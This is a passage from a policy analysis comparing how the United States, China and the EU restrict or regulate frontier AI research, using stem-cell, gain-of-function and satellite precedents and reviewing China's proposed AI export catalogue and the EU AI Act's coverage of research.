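Export controls could also hinder safety work. Models in development often lack the safeguards that developers add before release, so a foreign employee who tests one for dangerous abilities may get an answer that counts as controlled technology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about the June order, that a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worry the government.

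Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, told ChinaTalk that the administration generally exempted deemed exports from its controls on emerging technologies because it worried about the effect on business in the United States.

There is a real security argument for restricting foreign researchers' access. A researcher can return home knowing a training method, and a foreign government can put pressure on relatives who still live there. But nationality is a crude test of that risk, because an American can also sell secrets and a green card does not protect anyone's relatives from pressure. A foreign researcher who loses access may also accept a job abroad and take her knowledge with her, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

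Visa rules determine who can join the laboratory in the first place. They overlap with export controls because an employer that applies for an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, must certify whether it needs an export licence to share its technology with the person. The law caps new H-1B visas for most private employers at a combined 85,000 a year. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee to many new applications. Universities and small companies often can't afford that, but a frontier developer can for a researcher it badly wants.

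A visa limit can fail to slow dangerous research because a researcher who is refused a visa can do the same work in London or Beijing, where most American rules on training, testing and reporting do not apply. In California, she would be subject to all of them. A deemed-export rule does not remove her from American jurisdiction, though it may lead her to leave.

### Where controls can still affect open weights

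The June order worked because Anthropic could switch off its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, nevertheless listed export controls on such weights among the government's options in its *Policy Approaches*. The White House's newer plan for testing models before release leaves out open-weight models. One likely reason, Tech Brew suggests, is that anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, so reviewing those safeguards would achieve little.

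Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates differ considerably in how effective they could be.

Export controls on a model would be most effective just before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. BIS would probably first have to narrow the exemption for published information, as it did for computer files for making guns. A rule at this stage would also face the strongest constitutional opposition, and it would have little effect on a Chinese developer that trained its model in China.

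The United States can restrict what foreign developers use to build a model. Chip controls make large training runs harder, and limits on bulk use of American models could make distillation harder. Both can delay an open-weight model or make it less capable, but they don't affect a model that is already finished.

The government can also put a foreign developer on the Entity List. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) thought the Trump administration was certain to list some Chinese companies to protect investment in American frontier models. A listing does not by itself stop Americans from downloading what the company has published, because the list restricts exports and a download is an import.

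National Law Review warns that American users of Chinese models can break export law. An engineer who pastes a controlled chip design into a chatbot hosted in China has sent the design to China. If she downloads the model's weights and runs them on her own computer, the design stays there. Export law therefore gives companies a reason to prefer downloadable models, which nobody can recall once they have been released.

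Hosting is a weaker point of control. Serving an open-weight model to millions of people takes many chips, so a government can find and regulate the data centres that do it, but a criminal needs only a few chips to run a private copy that searches for software flaws.

In mid-June, around the time Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. The US government's testers judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. They later rated it comparable overall to an American model about six months older.

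## What happened when states restricted research before

Any national restriction on research carries the risk that somebody else will do the work. No American official, for example, could have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2. The United States has faced this problem before, when it restricted work on embryonic stem cells, dangerous viruses and commercial satellites. Much of that work continued with other money, in other countries or in a different form. It stopped most clearly where scientists depended on a single funder.

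### Stem cells and federal money

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Congress had already barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos, so Thomson used money from a biotechnology company, Geron. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for work on existing stem-cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) but not on new ones. He did not restrict private or state funding.

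Few of the old stem cell lines were useful for treating patients, because most had mouse cells mixed in. A scientist with federal grants who wanted to use new lines had to set up a separate laboratory. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute: "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect on American output. It took 16 landmark papers on human embryonic stem cells from a June 2001 government report and counted the later papers citing them each year, separating those with a US-based corresponding author from the rest. It did the same for 51 landmark papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the government had not restricted RNAi research. If the US fell behind other countries in stem cells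 but not in RNAi, the policy was the likely cause.

In 2001, the number of American stem-cell papers was 51% below the number predicted from the RNAi pattern. The gap was 59% in 2002 and 2003, or about 41 papers for every 100 predicted. It averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The decision made in August 2001 could hardly have halved that year's output, since a paper takes six months to a year to get from the start of a project to publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze the review of grant proposals. If they are right, the prospect of a restriction was enough to slow the field.

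Their percentages also don't measure the loss to the world's research, because they compare American output with foreign output, which rises when work moves abroad. Suppose each group would have published 100 papers without the restrictions. If the Americans publish 30 fewer and half of those papers appear abroad instead, the count is 70 against 115. That is a gap of 39%, but the world has lost 15 papers. If the Americans publish 39 fewer and none appear abroad, the gap is also 39%, but the world has lost 39 papers.

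American research recovered partly because some scientists found other money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Output fell by about a third at the 25 leading US universities and by 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities then recovered almost completely, while the others recovered only in part. Foreign partners also helped. The number of papers by purely American teams fell the most, while the number that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then held up.

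### Why a second study found almost no effect

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) examined 1,847 stem-cell papers published up to 2010 and concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on the total. American scientists contributed 34% of the papers, the same as their share of RNAi papers and slightly more than their 29% share of other stem-cell research.

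The two results are compatible because scientists published only 42 of those 1,847 papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, when Furman and colleagues found the steepest fall. Those years contribute little to a total that runs to 2010. The policy seems to have delayed American research for a few years without reducing it in the long term.

Vakili and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to state governments, which put $250 million into the field in 2007. California and Massachusetts eventually accounted for 42% of American publications. But the recovery began in 2004, and the first state grants, in New Jersey, came in December 2005. Private donors and foreign partners better explain the early part of the recovery.

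The policy did have a lasting effect on the creation of new cell lines, the narrow activity it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite work by Moon and Cho, who found that the American share of this research fell after 2001 while countries with looser rules did more of it. Such work made up less than a tenth of stem-cell papers, so the move abroad hardly shows in the totals, but a shift like this would matter to a government worried about one dangerous technique.

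Laws that bound scientists directly had a much bigger effect than the American limit on funding. Vakili and colleagues classify ten countries, including Germany, France and Italy, as "constrained", which typically meant that the research was illegal. Those countries produced 28% of other stem-cell papers between 1999 and 2010 but only 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, about 60% less than one would expect. Japan's place in this group is debatable, since Furman and colleagues count it as permissive, but leaving it out changes little, as the shares become 19% and 7%. Norms may explain some of the difference, because a country that outlaws this research probably has fewer scientists who want to do it.

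### Three years without new money for virus experiments

In 2011 two teams, one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and one at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had altered a deadly bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Experiments that give a virus or other agent new or stronger abilities are called gain-of-function research. Supporters hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, and critics feared an accident. Although no law required it, virologists agreed in early 2012 to stop for 60 days, and the pause lasted more than a year, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017).

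In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories, the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading through the air (U.S. government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials also stopped work under existing contracts but could only ask scientists with existing grants to pause. An agency head could make an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials expected the accompanying review to take 12 months, but it took 38.

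The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number affected at 21, of which 10 received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* reports that eight of the 11 projects that stayed halted were on flu and three were on MERS. By the end of the pause, Collins thought those 11 were probably obsolete, so for about half the affected projects the pause was close to a cancellation.

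Some of the scientists changed their methods. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at Wisconsin spent the three-year pause using a system without live virus to study how mutations help bird flu copy itself in mammalian cells. This was safer, and it left him well prepared for the riskier work he planned to do once the pause ended, which was to test the same mutations in real viruses.

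The pause also applied to research abroad that the US government funded. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, said his NIH-funded work had been on hold for several years. Private companies and foreign governments could still fund such experiments, and BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reports that US officials only encouraged scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. Some researchers wondered whether the experiments would move overseas. Nobody seems to have measured whether they did, so the stem-cell case is better evidence on relocation.

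Work could also continue because an official decided that it fell outside the definition. In 2016 NIH reviewed coronavirus experiments that the nonprofit EcoHealth was running with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account of released emails by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that NIH exempted the experiments, relying largely on EcoHealth's own assurances. The rule depended on what a scientist could "reasonably" expect an experiment to produce, and the scientist who wanted the grant was best placed to judge that.

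The pause also stopped work it was not meant to cover. Officials had promised to exempt the monitoring of circulating flu viruses, but Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said her stop-work order included this monitoring, according to WGBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014).

Restricting funding can also drive people out of a field. The NZ Herald reports that a virologist named Sutton, who had just finished bird flu experiments at the University of Maryland, told his wife it might be time to leave academic research. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied ordinary delays in NIH grants. In laboratories that relied on one major grant, a gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage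 points, or 40%. That figure includes people who lost their jobs and stayed, so it overstates how many left the country.

### From a review to a ban

In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal. Proposals had to meet eight criteria, including that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer experiment could answer the question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told CIDRAP that scientists could always meet the requirement about safer experiments by choosing a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether a particular strain could evolve the ability to spread between ferrets.

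President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 that returned to halting research, and NIH began suspending or terminating projects that spring. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries out the order. It bans federal funding, at home and abroad, for "dangerous" gain-of-function research on any biological agent, not just three viruses. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, or making it resistant to treatment, and the ban applies where an experiment could also do serious damage to society. Research that only might have such an outcome needs a favourable review by an independent board.

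The policy is meant to close several gaps left in 2014. Scientists must state in writing whether their work is covered, and each year the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say it is not. A university that takes any federal life-sciences money must look for covered experiments on its campus, whoever funds them, and report them annually. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that false statements could expose institutions to lawsuits for defrauding the government.

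But a company that takes no federal money can continue the research. The government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt similar checks and warns that refusal may count against them in future funding decisions, but it admits in a footnote that stopping all of this research would take further legislation. The policy also exempts most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, so a laboratory could use a federal grant to design a virus on a computer and a privately funded company could then build it.

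Equipment is not much of an obstacle either. CSET found that about 21% of gain- and loss-of-function experiments used serial passaging, in which scientists grow a virus in one batch of cells or animals after another until it adapts. Serial passaging requires no gene-editing tools, so a rule restricting those tools would not cover it.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That concern is reasonable, because officials stopped the wrong work in Schultz-Cherry's case under a much narrower rule.

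### Satellites without American parts

The satellite case concerns sales. After reports in the 1990s that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress classed commercial communications satellites as munitions in 1998. From 1999 they came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also covered missiles and fighter jets. Todd Tiahrt, the former congressman who opposes chip controls in Townhall, writes that foreign manufacturers built up suppliers outside the United States and advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which customers could buy without waiting for an American licence.

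Tiahrt argues that the rule undermined the American industry, but he gives no market shares. Foreign manufacturers might have gained market share anyway as they became more experienced. To separate the two causes, someone would have to compare satellites with a similar product that the rule didn't cover, as Furman and colleagues did with RNAi. The ITAR-free label is good evidence that the rule changed what foreign companies made, because the label would have had no commercial value without the rule, but it doesn't show how many sales American companies lost.

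Congress took nearly 15 years to loosen the satellite rule, and by then the Defense and State Departments had concluded that it was harming national security. Officials couldn't change the rule because Congress had written it into law. By contrast, an executive order ended the stem-cell policy in 2009, and an announcement ended the virus pause. The chip controls now in the defence bill would be as hard to undo as the satellite rule if they turned out to be a mistake.

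### How far frontier AI resembles these cases

| Case | What the government restricted | Who else could do the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells, United States | Federal money for new cell lines | Donors, states, laboratories abroad | Fell for about three years, then recovered |
| Stem cells, "constrained" countries | Usually the research itself | Laboratories in permissive countries | About 60% below the expected share |
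| Virus experiments, 2014–2017 | New federal money | Companies and foreign funders | About half of 21 projects halted, some work changed form |
| Satellites | Exports | Foreign manufacturers | Foreign companies designed out American parts |

Private investors pay for frontier AI, so withholding federal grants would affect the leading developers even less than it affected Harvard. Requiring a licence for training runs would be closer to the stem-cell laws in Germany and Italy, which applied to scientists regardless of who funded them. Those laws sharply reduced research at home, but more than half of the world's papers came from countries with permissive rules. A similar American law on AI would leave a smaller share of the world's research capacity beyond its reach, because the United States has most of the computing power.

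Frontier AI research is also expensive to move, so leakage should be lower than it was for stem cells. NIH spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, and a single university could raise that much from donors. But no donor or foreign partner could easily replace OpenAI's chips.

This argument applies only to large training runs. A search for better algorithms can need as little equipment as a virus experiment, and a scientist who reads about the result can repeat it anywhere. Finished weights are easier to move than anything in the three cases, because a thief only has to copy a file. A virologist who emigrates has to find a secure laboratory and build up a new collection of viruses. As with satellites, foreign customers have a reason to design their systems without American chips, though Huawei is still a long way from replacing Nvidia.

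Restricting one company is the weakest option. While Anthropic's models were offline in June, customers did not have to look abroad for a substitute. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* noted that models close to the frontier were still available from OpenAI and Google.

A delay on the scale of the stem-cell case would matter more in AI. American stem-cell research was well below its expected level for about three years. If American frontier AI research halted, the closest Chinese developers would need roughly 7 to 14 months to catch up. If American AI research fell as far as stem-cell research did and recovered as slowly, a Chinese company would probably be in the lead by the time it recovered.

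Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a restriction when their field is exciting, other funding is available and they disagree with the reasons for the restriction. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions. The third is less certain, because the heads of several leading developers have asked for a slowdown. The virologists' pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted over a year, which suggests that researchers who share a government's worry can hold back for longer than anybody asks. However, those virologists were a small group and had no investors waiting for results.

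These cases provide little evidence about secret research. The stem-cell studies count published papers, which academics have strong reasons to produce, so a project that continued in secret would look like one that had stopped. AI companies already keep much of their work private. A ban might lead them to hide more of it, and the government would need inspectors to check whether a project had stopped.

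The number of projects stopped is also a poor measure of how much risk a pause removed. If one of the ten virus projects that received exceptions was riskier than all 11 that stopped combined, the pause left most of the risk in place. A law that halted nine careful AI developers and missed a reckless one would do the same.

A restriction in one country can attract newcomers from others. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which scientists and others described American reluctance over stem cell research as their chance to make a difference in the field. Chinese AI developers could see an American slowdown the same way, if their government let them take advantage of it.

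## How China controls its own AI research and technology

The Chinese government regulates its frontier developers mainly when they offer a model to the Chinese public and when technology leaves the country. A Chinese laboratory can otherwise train a model and use it in-house with few legal duties that depend on how dangerous the model is.

### Rules for public services

China had no dedicated national AI law as of December 4, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026). The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with other agencies in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes almost any general chatbot. The CAC can therefore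 keep a model off the Chinese market. A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the output and correct the fault, for instance by training the model further.

The Measures exempt companies, universities and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that keeps a model in-house to help build the next one therefore has no obligations to the CAC under them. California, by contrast, requires large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of using models internally.

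The Chinese rules affect training by requiring providers to use data from lawful sources. The National Data Administration proposed more rules of this kind in November. According to etnet's report on the draft (2026), they would determine how companies may use data for training and require companies to prevent output that endangers national security or conflicts with mainstream values. Neither set of rules limits how much computing power a company uses or what its model can do.

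The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contains an article on AI that commits the state to support research on theory and algorithms, to develop training data and computing power, and to strengthen ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is a statement of policy that promotes research more clearly than it restricts it, and it gives no official a specific power to stop a training run.

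Enforcement has concentrated on the content users see. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement in 2026 to new sector rules and the duty to label AI-generated content. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations.

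Officials are now preparing rules on frontier risks. In September they published version 3.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says extends to AI agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance without penalties. China's national standards body (2026) has also ordered work on a mandatory standard for the safe use of agents. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg, describes a broader set of planned standards that cover the possibility of AI escaping human control. These could regulate training directly, but the government has given no timetable.

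### Announcement 48

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or require an export licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists 14 prohibitions and 26 licence requirements. Of the 40 items, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The first part of the law firm JT&N's guide to the revised catalogue (2026) lists 6 of the AI items as prohibitions and 17 as licence requirements.

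The AI prohibitions cover technology for generating malicious code that evades defences and can attack critical systems, high-performance agents for military or core government use, and certain systems for detecting deepfakes. They also cover models trained on "core data". Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains this as data whose leak could seriously threaten political security, the economy or the public interest. The licence requirements cover frontier models, advanced agents, AI and memory chip designs, tools for finding software flaws, and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

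The item on frontier models covers weights, source code, architecture and methods that speed up training or inference. A model falls under it if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations of compute, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that by October 20 no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, but that four had passed the parameter threshold.

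The difference comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. A common approximation for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use at one time × pieces of text

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at a time, as its name indicates. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10¹³), a fifth of the threshold. A network of the same size that used all its parameters at once would have taken about 5 × 10²⁶. The parameter test therefore covers large Chinese models that an American-style compute threshold would miss, although a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model.

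A separate licence requirement covers models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. JT&N points out that a company could need this licence even if the data itself never left China. The draft makes exceptions if the data is already lawfully public, or if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it.

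The list was not final on December 5. The public could comment until November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated it as a proposal on December 3. But companies have had to register exports of all 40 technologies since the day of the announcement. According to MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026), a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party take over the technology's owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

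Through registration, MOFCOM learns who is receiving which technology, where and for what purpose. The requirement also applies to transfers that had begun but not finished by October 16. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement, and suggests that officials want the information to help them decide what to license.

### What counts as an export

The proposed treatment of a model on the restricted list depends on what the foreign user receives. The table is based on the ministry's answers to journalists, which the technology site ITHome (2026) published in full, and on JT&N's analysis of those answers.

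| How the model reaches foreigners | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a developer interface | No export licence |
| As a "lightweight" version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| As weights that a foreign customer runs | An export that needs a licence, even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property |
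| As newly published weights | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The United States does nearly the reverse. The June order restricted online use of Anthropic's models, while US export rules exempt most published weights. American companies usually sell access to their models and Chinese companies usually publish the weights, so each government has claimed control over the channel its leading developers rely on most.

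Much therefore depends on how long automatic licences take. The ministry promises that companies will be able to export almost as soon as they file. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences, and that the equivalent for imported goods usually takes ten working days. A wait of that length would be a minor nuisance for a company that publishes a few models a year.

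The first weeks of registration went smoothly. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run more efficiently. On October 22, according to ITHome, a state broadcaster's social media account said that DeepSeek and the AI company MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. State media had a reason to report good news, but a delay of at most six days is hard to call a crackdown on open models.

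The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) predicts that the restrictions will hamper development, because Chinese laboratories are training ever larger models. Alibaba, for example, plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But the catalogue would not require a licence to train such models. Any harm to development would be indirect, for example if MOFCOM delayed the releases that attract foreign users to Chinese companies. Companies therefore have an incentive to publish large models before the rules are final.

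### Researchers and company sales

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials were also telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. This was guidance rather than a published ban. It restricts travel by Chinese researchers who already have sensitive knowledge, unlike American deemed-export rules, which restrict what foreign researchers may learn.

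The best documented case involving a company is Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk, MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and then a security review headed by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, led to its reversal. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review.

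Beijing had already used the catalogue for a similar purpose. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue. Announcement 48 would make such interventions more routine, because the registration duty covers a foreign takeover even if no file crosses a border. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists what happens when a foreign investor buys a minority stake as an open question.

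These measures can keep research inside China, but they don't slow it down. The Manus founders could continue the same work in Beijing.

### Safety, industry or bargaining power

MOFCOM says it aims to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson warning that AI able to write and alter malicious code by itself could, in the wrong hands, threaten "the shared security of humanity". Some items fit this explanation well. According to Colville, the item on malicious code covers systems that can escape from test environments and copy themselves. The biomedical list would prohibit exports of techniques for gain-of-function research on pathogens.

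Other parts of the proposal look more like industrial policy. The ministry told journalists that it would promptly remove technologies that were no longer advanced. That makes sense for trade secrets, but a method of attacking power stations remains dangerous after somebody invents a better one. The top-ten test has the same weakness, because a model could drop off the list when competitors overtook it, even if its dangerous abilities had not changed. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interpreted the previous additions, on battery manufacturing, as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in those technologies.

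The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the controls are mostly about leverage, since the proposal requires a licence only when foreigners would hold a model's weights and so no longer depend on its provider. Foreigners who use a Chinese model online remain dependent, and no licence is required for them. The article also says that chip designs and large computing clusters carry no misuse risk. This goes too far, because a government worried about dangerous training runs would want to control such clusters.

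The timing of the announcement is consistent with bargaining, as it came weeks after President Xi visited the White House and the two countries agreed to cut some tariffs. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that the announcement showed how fragile the trade truce was. MOFCOM has also shown that it can use licensing to apply pressure without changing a rule. In 2025 it processed rare-earth export applications so slowly that foreign manufacturers ran short of the materials. Withholding a language model would do less damage, because customers could switch to another one.

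Chinese officials may not separate these motives. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". Industry and leverage best explain the list's breadth, while fear of misuse explains a few of its prohibitions.

### The two systems compared

Both governments can act within a day. MOFCOM's registration requirement and the letter restricting Anthropic's models both took effect immediately. China can also finish a rule quickly. On November 30 it announced export controls on legged robots and their software, which take effect on December 29. According to ITHome's text of the announcement (2026), the controls exempt motion-control technology for basic research.

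Announcement 48 was more transparent than the June order. MOFCOM published numerical thresholds and asked for comments, while the US government never published its letter to Anthropic. But the Chinese travel guidance was also unpublished, and Chinese companies have much less chance of contesting a decision than American ones. Anthropic won one lawsuit against the Pentagon and lost another. In China, the Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final, so a company in Manus's position cannot challenge them in court. The Export Control Law, which covers the robots but is not the basis of the technology catalogue, also leaves the final decision on a refused licence to the government.

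Chinese courts hear disputes about AI, and Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) counts more than sixty publicly reported cases, on subjects such as copyright, defamation and data. In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for these disputes, which makes developers liable mainly when they are at fault. Neither the cases nor the guidance provides a way to challenge an order to stop research. The United States differs less from China on export controls than on other measures, because Congress has shielded BIS from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies.

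There is little evidence that China or the United States has restricted AI research itself because it was dangerous. The American June order came closest, but it left Anthropic free to train more models. China's proposed ban on exporting AI for malicious code would still let Chinese laboratories develop it at home, and the military might well buy it. In biology, by contrast, the United States has stopped funding experiments because of what they might create. China's planned standards would be a comparable step for AI only if they let officials halt a training run because of what the model might be able to do.

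## How one state's rules change what other governments do

A state that restricts AI research at home loses less to leakage if other governments adopt similar rules. Neither the United States nor China can order the other to do so, but governments often borrow from each other's laws, which political scientists call policy diffusion. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) explains it by coercion, competition, learning and emulation. In AI, a state can set conditions on access to its market, withhold something that others need, or offer an example worth following. Its rules can also provoke other governments to compete or retaliate.

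One government's influence on another is hard to prove, because two governments that pass similar laws a year apart may both be reacting to the same accident. A recorded threat from one government to the other is better evidence, and so is an arbitrary detail that appears in both laws.

### Selling to a strict market

Bradford named the best-known version of this influence in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, and expanded it into a book of the same name in 2020. When the European Union sets a strict rule for products sold to its 450 million people, a foreign company must comply or leave that market. A company that complies will sell the European version everywhere if making separate versions costs more than it saves. It may then lobby its own government for the same rule, so that domestic competitors bear the same cost.

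In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung call a company's choice to follow European rules worldwide a "de facto" effect and a foreign law modelled on the European one a "de jure" effect. Companies are most likely to comply worldwide when the European market is large, the European rule is stricter than those elsewhere, the regulator is competent, customers will keep buying despite higher prices, and separate versions for different markets are expensive.

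In *All Politics Is Global*, Drezner (2007) also ties a state's regulatory power to the size of its market, but he argues that rules become global mainly when the great powers agree on them. If the EU and the United States disagree, he expects rival standards, with each side recruiting smaller countries.

A developer will also comply with a government's rules only while access to that market is worth more than compliance costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns $3 billion a year in profit in the EU. If EU rules cost it $100 million, it will comply. If they forced it to stop using its best model in-house for six months, and falling behind competitors cost it $5 billion, it would do better to leave. Meta made a similar choice in 2024, when it kept its new multimodal Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A government with a large market can therefore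 obtain documents and safety tests much more easily than a halt to research.

### What the EU asks of developers

The EU has few frontier developers, so its AI Act tests whether having a market is enough to influence other governments. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". GPT-4 would have exceeded this second threshold in 2023, and California's threshold is ten times higher. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ figure.

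A company must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing a systemic-risk model, and must assess and reduce the model's risks, including loss of control. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to the model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

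The Commission has started gently, with its AI Office preferring what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* sorts into two groups. One group went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

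The office had about 125 staff this autumn, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain called the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Regulatory capacity is one of Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions, and they expected the EU to have plenty of it.

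### Whether the Act covers research

The EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model is put on the market or into service. It also exempts models that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (text published by ETO AGORA). But the Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a developer's duties begin with the large pre-training run and last until the model is retired.

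The two positions are compatible for a model that the developer will sell in Europe, because the developer must then have managed the risks throughout development. They conflict over a model that never reaches the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question. He prefers to read the Act as covering internal use, unless the model serves only scientific research, and as exempting earlier development.

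Even on that reading, the Act might not apply to models used outside the Union. One of Pistillo's arguments depends on the phrase "for own use in the Union". A company whose staff in San Francisco use a model to design its successor could say that it is not using the model in the Union. Pistillo bases another argument on AI output used in Europe, but a court would have to decide whether a successor model counts as such output.

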